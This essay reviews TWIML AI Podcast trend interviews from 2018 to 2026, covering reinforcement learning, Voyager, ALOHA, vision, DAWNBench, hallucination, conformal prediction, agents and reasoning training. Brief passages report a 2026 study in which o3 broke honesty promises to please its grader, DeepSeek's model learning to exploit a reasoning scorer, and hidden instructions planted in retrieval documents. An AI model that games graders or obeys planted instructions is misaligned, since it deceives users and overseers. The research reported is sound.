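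Levine and colleagues had built a method of this kind, and it was on the episode's reading list. In one test, they trained three agents on the same conversations about guessing a picture, but with different rewards. One agent was rewarded only for questions that led to the right picture, while the others also lost points for questions that drew a yes or no, or any uninformative reply. Levine admitted that these tasks were not especially hard and that it was unclear how well the approach would scale. He also mentioned negative results on offline RL. Listeners commenting on an older TWIML AI Podcast page attributed those results to Sham Kakade.

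TWIML's show notes mention Levine's predictions for 2023 but don't list them, and the transcript covers only the passage on preferences, so the predictions can't be scored. The broader prediction in the essay, that RL would train language models to accomplish tasks as well as to satisfy users, was right, but the method was different. OpenAI's o3, for example, learned from its own graded attempts rather than mainly from recordings of people at work.

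That kind of training can also teach a model to please its grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested a late version of o3 from a run without safety training. After fine-tuning on documents that said the grader rewarded finishing the task, the model broke a promise of honesty 87% of the time, compared with 9% when the documents said the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

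### Voyager and ALOHA

Azizzadenesheli returned in February 2024 to discuss how RL researchers were using language models. The summary of *AI Trends 2024* (2024) gives two main examples, Voyager and a robot called ALOHA.

Minecraft has no fixed goal. Players gather materials and make better tools, moving from wood to stone, iron and diamond. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a written description of the player's surroundings, belongings and past successes and failures, and asked it to suggest the next task. GPT-4 then wrote a short program to carry it out. In one case the program tried to make an acacia axe, which does not exist in the game, and after an error message GPT-4 changed it to a wooden axe. A second copy of GPT-4 judged whether each task was complete. If a task was still incomplete after four rounds of corrections, Voyager moved on to another task.

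Voyager stored programs that worked in a library, indexed by a description of what they did. For each new task, it retrieved the five most relevant programs, which GPT-4 could build on. For instance, a program for making sticks could become a step in making a shovel.

In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other language-model agents in the comparison. It reached wooden tools up to 15.3 times faster and iron tools 6.4 times faster. It was the only system to make diamond tools, which it did in one of three runs. The number of items fell by 93% when the team chose tasks at random instead of asking GPT-4, and by 73% without the second copy of GPT-4 to check the work. The library mattered most later on, since without it the agent still made iron tools in every run but never diamond ones.

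These comparisons make Voyager look somewhat better than it is. The team had adapted the rival agents from text tasks, and every agent used ready-made commands for moving and crafting. Wang and colleagues left out earlier systems that played from the screen with low-level controls, because the comparison would have been unfair. Voyager is good evidence that a language model can plan and learn from mistakes, but it provides little evidence about whether one could handle the perception and movement that a robot needs.

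The podcast's summary calls Voyager an RL agent, which is a loose use of the term. Voyager learns by trial and error, but it has no numerical reward and GPT-4's parameters never change. It stores everything it learns as programs and text.

ALOHA is even further from the summary's theme of language models improving RL, because the original system used neither a language model nor a reward. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes the system, which cost less than $20,000 to build. A person moves two small robot arms by hand, and two larger arms copy the movements while four cameras record. A network then learns to imitate the person from the camera images and joint positions.

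The main difficulty is that small errors build up. When the gripper is slightly out of place, the network receives input that was not in the demonstrations, responds badly and moves the gripper further off. Zhao and colleagues had the network predict a whole sequence of movements at a time, which gives errors fewer chances to build up, and averaged overlapping predictions to keep the motion smooth. With about ten minutes of demonstrations per task, the robot could put a battery into its slot or open a small condiment cup 80–90% of the time. Finn and Levine, the RL guests for 2019 and 2022, co-wrote the paper.

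The approach has lasted. *ALOHA Unleashed* used much more demonstration data to handle soft objects, and *Mobile ALOHA* put the arms on a moving base. *Low-Cost Mobile Bimanual Manipulation for Long-Horizon Toilet Cleaning* (2026) describes both as background to its own cleaning robot.

Azizzadenesheli also discussed the risks of letting RL make decisions in finance, healthcare and agriculture. His 2022 and 2024 lists both include the same two papers on using data collected under an old decision rule to estimate how a new one would perform. Such estimates matter in medicine, where testing a bad rule on patients could hurt them.

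The summary mentions his top predictions without listing them, but it does report his view that greater computing power would be critical to general intelligence. The examples give this view mixed support. Voyager found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the code as when the weaker GPT-3.5 did, and by outside estimates GPT-4 took far more computing power to train. ALOHA made its gains with cheap robot arms, 50 demonstrations per task and a better way of predicting movements. Computing power could be necessary but not sufficient, and the claim can't be clearly tested because the summary gives neither a date nor a definition of general intelligence.

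### Computer vision

Ganju's themes for 2018 were architecture search, learning from simulation and augmented reality. In architecture search, a program designs a neural network by trying many arrangements of layers. Simulation provides training images with perfect labels, but a network trained on them may fail on real photographs. One paper on TWIML's list addresses this by randomly varying the simulated scenes, so that the real world looks to the network like one more variation. Another, *Soccer on Your Tabletop*, reconstructs a football match in 3D from video, so that a viewer with a headset can watch it on a table.

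Zamir's episode a year later covered vision for robots, 3D vision and self-supervised learning. One paper TWIML listed, *Does Computer Vision Matter for Action?*, shifts the measure of progress from labelling pictures correctly to helping a machine do something.

For 2020, TWIML's summary of Turaga's interview describes a revival of physics-based thinking about scenes. The first new paper on the list is NeRF, which trains a network to represent a single scene from photographs. Given a point in space and a viewing direction, the network predicts the colour and density at that point. A program adds up these predictions along each ray of light to produce an image. It then compares the image with a real photograph and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. After training, the program can use the network to draw the scene from angles that no camera recorded.

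Gkioxari discussed NeRF again in January 2022, but by then methods from language research had reached computer vision. She compared convolutional networks, which had dominated vision for years, with transformers, the type of network behind BERT and GPT-3. One paper on TWIML's list presents a method that cuts an image into small squares and processes them like words in a sentence. The list even includes BERT itself, along with CLIP, OpenAI's system for matching pictures with text. The conversation suggested that another "ImageNet moment" was near, a reference to the photo-recognition contest where a deep network's win in 2012 turned the field towards deep learning. The prediction was a good one, as image generators that follow written instructions reached a wide public later in 2022.

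By January 2024, most of the themes involved language. In the TWIML AI Podcast's *AI Trends 2024* (2024), Naila Murray discussed controllable image generation, visual programming, 3D Gaussian splatting and models that combine vision with LLMs. In visual programming, a language model answers a question about a picture by writing a program. To work out how many muffins each child in a photo can have, the program might call one tool to find the muffins and another to find the children, then divide the number of muffins by the number of children.

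Language models had changed what people could do with vision systems, but much of the progress in computer vision still came from vision research. Among the other work on the list, ControlNet lets a user guide an image generator with a sketch or outline as well as text, because an exact pose is hard to describe in words. Gaussian splatting continued the line from NeRF, replacing the network with many small, soft-edged blobs that a computer can draw in real time. DINOv2 learned useful features from unlabeled images, using the kind of self-supervised learning that Zamir had discussed four years earlier.

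Simulation was another topic from Ganju's list that came up in later episodes, by then mainly as a way to train robots. Successive versions of Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces, are on the vision lists for 2019, 2021 and 2023, and Habitat is also on Finn's list. Murray's list also includes RT-2, a model that applies knowledge from the web to controlling a robot, and Voyager, which had no visual input. The version of GPT-4 available to Voyager's developers accepted only text, so when Voyager built a house in Minecraft, people had to look at it and tell the program what was wrong.

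## The general machine learning episodes and the interviews of 2025 and 2026

By early 2024, the RL and vision reviews included GPT-4, and it changed the general machine learning review even more. In December 2018, the general review's guests discussed cheaper training and who takes part in the field. Five years later, the general interview was mostly about LLMs. The series then narrowed to one interview a year, on agents in 2025 and on LLMs in 2026.

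### Cheaper training and a wider field

Howard founded fast.ai, a small research group that teaches deep learning and writes free software for it. TWIML's summary of his interview covers the papers, tools and techniques that were making deep learning accessible to more developers. The first item on the reading list is DAWNBench, a Stanford competition that Howard's team had entered that spring.

DAWNBench compared the time and money needed to reach a fixed accuracy, while most benchmarks of the time compared accuracy itself. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a network's five best guesses had to include the right label 93% of the time. The official results of the first round are in Petrik (2018), *DAWNBench v1 Deep Learning Benchmark Results*, and the final records are on Stanford DAWN's *DAWNBench* page.

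| ImageNet entry | Training time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford's starting entry | 10 days 10 hours 42 minutes | $1,112.64 |
| Google, one machine, April 2018 | 8 hours 53 minutes | $58.53 |
| fast.ai, one machine, April 2018 | 2 hours 58 minutes | $72.50 |
| fast.ai and partners, 16 machines, August 2018 | 18 minutes | about $40 |
| Alibaba, 16 machines, March 2020 | 2 minutes 38 seconds | $14.42 |

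Howard (2018), *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25*, gives a much lower cost for the April run than the official $72.50. The team had rented spare "spot" capacity from Amazon at about a third of the normal price, while DAWNBench calculated every entry's cost at the normal price. The $40 for August must also be discounted, since 16 machines at the official April rate would have cost about $118. At official prices, Google's entry was cheaper than fast.ai's.

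Much of the speed came from progressive resizing. The team began training on images 128 pixels wide and finished on ones 288 pixels wide. Small images need fewer calculations and are good enough for learning what cats and dogs generally look like, but the network later needs larger ones to tell breeds apart.

On CIFAR10, which contains much smaller pictures, the team used super-convergence, which slowly raises the size of each adjustment to the network far above the usual level. The best time fell from 2 hours 31 minutes to 2 minutes 54 seconds, although the winning entry also used eight processors instead of one. Super-convergence did not reach the required accuracy on ImageNet.

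In *Now anyone can train Imagenet in 18 minutes* (2018), Howard rejected the view that big results need big computers: "It's never been true, and there's no reason that will change." He pointed out that researchers had invented many of the field's standard techniques without large machines. But DAWNBench supports a narrower claim, that clever methods can cut the cost of reproducing an existing result. It didn't test whether a small team could reach a new one, and less than two years later GPT-3 got much of its ability from its size.

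Raschka's 2026 view fits the later history better. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for State of AI in 2026*, he said that no company would have a technology to itself, because researchers change jobs often. He expected budgets and hardware to distinguish companies instead.

Anandkumar's interview came out three days after Howard's. According to TWIML, it covered breakthroughs in inclusivity and diversity as well as technical ones. The list includes the groups Black in AI, LatinX in AI and Queer in AI, and *Exascale Deep Learning for Climate Analytics*, a project that used a supercomputer rather than rented machines like Howard's.

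### Gebru's and Lipton's reviews

Gebru's interview on 2019 returned to inclusion. In its summary, TWIML credits Black in AI, Women in Machine Learning and other groups with "huge steps forward" in diversifying NeurIPS. The reading list also covers bias in AI systems. *Lipstick on a Pig* examined methods for removing gender bias from the numbers that represent words. It found that the methods mostly hid the bias, because stereotypically female jobs such as hairdresser and receptionist still clustered together afterward.

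Two other papers on the list, both co-written by Gebru, propose better documentation. A model card states what a model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. A datasheet records where a dataset came from and how its makers collected it. AI companies have taken up the idea and now commonly publish a "system card" with a new model. The company usually writes the card itself, so its usefulness to outsiders depends on how much the company chooses to disclose.

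TWIML's page for Lipton's interview that winter has little on the conversation, but one theme of its reading list is models that do well on a test and worse elsewhere. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new photographs by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could. Existing models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on them. The models that had done best on the old photographs also tended to do best on the new ones, so the old rankings were still informative even though the scores were too high.

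Other papers on the list consider people who change their behaviour to get a better decision from a model, such as by opening an extra credit card to raise a credit score. A lender can respond by setting a stricter threshold, but that can hurt honest applicants who can't afford to raise their scores this way.

No general interview on 2020 is known, so Lipton's next review, in January 2022, is the first known since GPT-3. TWIML's summary mentions "NLP Eating AI" and a recent slowdown in innovation, but doesn't attribute either view to Lipton, who may have disputed them. Bohannon had made both points about language research that winter, and Azizzadenesheli would soon argue that RL had only appeared to slow down.

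Lipton co-wrote one of the listed papers, *Does Pretraining for Summarization Require Knowledge Transfer?*, which complicates the story of language models taking over. He and his colleagues pretrained models on documents made of random strings of characters, and these models summarised articles nearly as well as models pretrained on real text. For summarisation at least, most of the benefit of pretraining did not come from knowledge about the world.

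The list also includes WILDS, a set of tests in which the training and test data come from different places, such as different hospitals. Lipton's *Fair Machine Learning Under Partial Compliance* modelled a job market in which only some employers adopt a fairness rule, and found that the improvement could be much smaller than those employers' share of the market.

### Dietterich on hallucination and memory

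Dietterich's January 2024 interview covered hallucination, ways to measure a model's uncertainty, and the choice between one large network and a system of separate modules. The podcast's reading list includes a talk he had been giving since 2023. *What's Wrong with LLMs (Large Language Models)* (atakancetinsoy, 2023) describes his presentation of it in Valencia that year. The slides of a later version, *What's Wrong with Large Language Models* (Dietterich, 2024), set out the argument in detail.

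Dietterich's main argument is that an LLM is a statistical model of a knowledge base, but people want the knowledge base itself. His example is a table of four business executives, three in California and one in Oregon. Karen Lynch, who works in Rhode Island, is not in the table. If someone asks where she works, a database returns "unknown", while a statistical model of the same table returns California with 75% probability and Oregon with 25%.

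For the same reason, an LLM tends to replace an unusual truth with something more probable, which Dietterich called "auto-correcting the world". GPT-4 hallucinated on 40% of deliberately misleading questions, according to his slides. An LLM's facts are also spread across its parameters, so they are expensive to update and hard to trace to a source.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a partial remedy. A program searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt, so the collection works as a memory outside the network. People can correct a document without retraining the model, and the answer can cite its source. In one system Dietterich described, retrieval also allowed the network to be ten times smaller.

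But the model can still mix text from the documents with what it learned in training. In a 2023 evaluation of four search chatbots, reported in the slides, the cited sources did not fully support 48.5% of the sentences. An attacker can also plant false text or hidden instructions in the documents.

Dietterich therefore wanted to separate language skill from knowledge. One module would understand and produce sentences. Others would store facts, remember past conversations, plan, reason formally and monitor the whole system. The facts would be stored in a knowledge graph, a network of short statements such as "E. W. Scripps owns KTNV-TV". In the slides, he acknowledged serious gaps in the plan. People disagree about what is true, and a graph of short statements is a poor way to represent a process such as water filling a container.

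Developers have adopted about half of this. In the 2026 interview, Raschka said it was normal for LLMs to search the web and use calculators, and that such tools reduced hallucination without ending it. But the central network still combines language and factual knowledge, and its design had changed little. Dietterich also made predictions for 2024, but the podcast's summary doesn't include them, so they can't be scored.

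### What conformal prediction guarantees

Several papers on Dietterich's list are about detecting when a model might be wrong. SelfCheckGPT asks a model the same question several times and treats disagreement between the answers as a sign of fabrication. Another paper covers conformal prediction, which comes with a mathematical guarantee.

Suppose a model identifies animals in photographs, and its user wants the right answer to be missing no more than 10% of the time. The user first collects 99 labeled photographs that weren't in the model's training data. For each one, the user calculates a score that is higher when the model did worse, such as one minus the probability it gave to the right animal.

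The user then sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold, where n is the number of photographs and α is the error rate. Here that is 100 × 0.9, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.8, the user keeps every animal that scores 0.8 or less for a new photograph, which means every animal with a model probability of at least 20%. If the model gives 55% to husky, 30% to wolf and less than 20% to everything else, the result is "husky or wolf". If it gives 97% to husky, the result is "husky".

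If the new photograph comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of ranking in the first 90, in which case the list includes the right animal. This guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong, although a poor model will produce long, unhelpful lists.

The 90% is an average, so it doesn't guarantee that rate for each photograph or each kind of animal. If nine photographs in ten show common animals, the method could succeed on 93% of those and only 63% of the rare ones, and still average 90%. The guarantee also fails if the new photographs differ from the old, for example when a camera moves to another forest. Both problems make chatbots a hard case, because users keep asking new kinds of questions. Chatbots also answer in free text, so there is no short list of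 options to choose from.

### Dibia on agents

Dibia's interview came out a year after Dietterich's. TWIML's summary lists reasoning, acting, communicating and adapting as the abilities that set agents apart from ordinary software. Its examples include Anthropic's Claude with Computer Use and OpenAI's Operator, which use a computer through its screen much as a person does.

The speakers compared ways of organising several agents. In a graph design, the developer lays out the steps and the paths between them in advance. A travel booking program, for example, might always search for flights, check the price and then ask the user to confirm. This design is easy to inspect, but the program may have no path for handling a problem the developer did not foresee.

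Microsoft's AutoGen framework uses the actor model, an idea from the 1970s for programs that do many things at once. An actor has private memory and affects other actors only by sending messages. When it receives a message, it can update its memory, send messages or create new actors. In AutoGen, each agent can be an actor. A coding agent might send a program to a testing agent, which replies with an error message, while a third agent searches the documentation without waiting for either. Because no agent can alter another's memory, a developer can replace one or move it to a different computer without rewriting the rest. But messages can arrive in an order nobody planned, which makes mistakes harder to trace.

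Evaluating agents was another subject. GAIA, a benchmark on the reading list, consists of questions that may require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, but have one short correct answer. When it was introduced in 2023, people scored 92% and GPT-4 with plugins scored 15%. A short answer is easy to mark, but it doesn't show which step went wrong, or whether the agent did something harmful on the way to a correct result.

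Many useful tasks have no single right answer, so developers often use another LLM to grade the output. The summary mentions the implications of relying on these judges, which can make mistakes and have their own preferences.

Dibia and Charrington also discussed how agents would reshape software engineering. The summary includes no measurable forecast, but the next interview has first-hand evidence. By February 2026, Raschka was using LLMs that could read a whole folder of code and run tests themselves, and Charrington had built about half a dozen tools for the podcast with their help. Both found that the work took more effort than social media suggested. Raschka needed several attempts to get a simple PDF converter working. When an LLM added a dark-mode button to his website in the wrong place, he found it quicker to edit the file himself than to keep asking for corrections.

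### Raschka on reasoning

Raschka expected three areas to get the most attention in 2026: training models to reason, using more computing power on each answer, and running models in a loop as agents. A machine-generated transcript of the TWIML interview exists, so his views are better documented than those of most earlier guests.

Self-consistency is a simple way to use more computing power on an answer. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness, and a program takes the most common answer. If a model has a 60% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question and answers five times independently, the majority is right 68% of the time.

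The gain depends on how accurate each answer is. If each has a 40% chance of being right, the majority of five is right only 32% of the time. Answers from one model are also not really independent, because a misconception behind one wrong answer is likely to cause others. Five answers take about five times as much computation as one, so Raschka would save the method for questions that need it.

Self-refinement is a related method in which a model criticises its answer and then revises it. Raschka had found in his experiments that this sometimes turned a right answer into a wrong one.

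Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards changes the model itself. A program checks the model's answers, whereas RLHF relies on a second network's estimate of what people prefer. In his TWIML interview, Raschka describes how this works for mathematics. The model writes its final answer in a marked box, and a program extracts it and compares it with the known solution, treating equivalent forms such as 4/6 and 2/3 as equal. Since checking costs almost nothing, the model can practise on as many attempts as the developer can afford to generate.

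GRPO, the training algorithm Raschka covers in his new book, compares attempts at the same problem. If two out of eight answers are right and each right answer earns one point, the average is 0.25. The right answers score 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below it, so training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right or all are wrong, there is no difference to learn from, so problems must be neither too easy nor too hard.

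A model rewarded only for its final answer can earn the reward with faulty reasoning. The Chinese company DeepSeek also tried scoring the reasoning when it developed its R1 model, but reported that this was unsuccessful, partly because the model could learn to exploit the scorer. Raschka saw more promise in DeepSeek's later work on mathematics, where one model graded whole solutions and another checked the grader.

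He said an early approach for code was to reward programs that compiled, although a program can compile and still do the wrong thing. He had trouble naming other fields where a program could check the answers. His best suggestion was drug design, where the laws of physics limit the possible angles between atoms.

### Reliability and continual learning

Raschka doubted that adding more agents was the best way forward. He argued that when several models depend on each other, each one adds a chance of failure. A chain of ten steps that each work 95% of the time works only about 60% of the time. He thought that improving the individual model would help most, and that companies would also begin to train models specifically to work together.

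In its summary, TWIML promises a discussion of where multi-agent systems "add real value", but Raschka said in the interview that he had no concrete experience with them. Dibia, who worked on such systems, was better placed to judge them but also had more reason to favour them. Raschka's one dated forecast was that agents might be able to book a holiday reliably by the end of 2026.

He was more doubtful about continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its release. He called it perhaps the field's biggest dream and saw no path to a reliable version. A company can't afford a separate large model for every user, and an automatic update to a shared model might make it worse for everyone. A model can look up recent events on the web, but it may find isolated facts and miss their wider consequences. Dietterich had described much the same problem two years earlier, when he complained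 that facts stored in a network were hard to update.

Raschka also suspected that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, would seem almost as good as ChatGPT if it had the same interface. But Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, interviewed with him on the Lex Fridman Podcast, saw a real difference in quality and said the American models gave better answers than the open Chinese ones.

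### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics advanced much further that year than Raschka had predicted. In August 2026, *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* (Howlett) reported that Claude had made progress on a related problem but could not prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

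Lean removes one of the limits Raschka described because it checks the reasoning as well as the result, so it rejects a model's faulty proof even when the conclusion is correct.

The proof fits Raschka's account, in which models improve fastest where a program can check their answers. But both Claude and an expert mathematician worked on the proof, so it is an imperfect test of that account.
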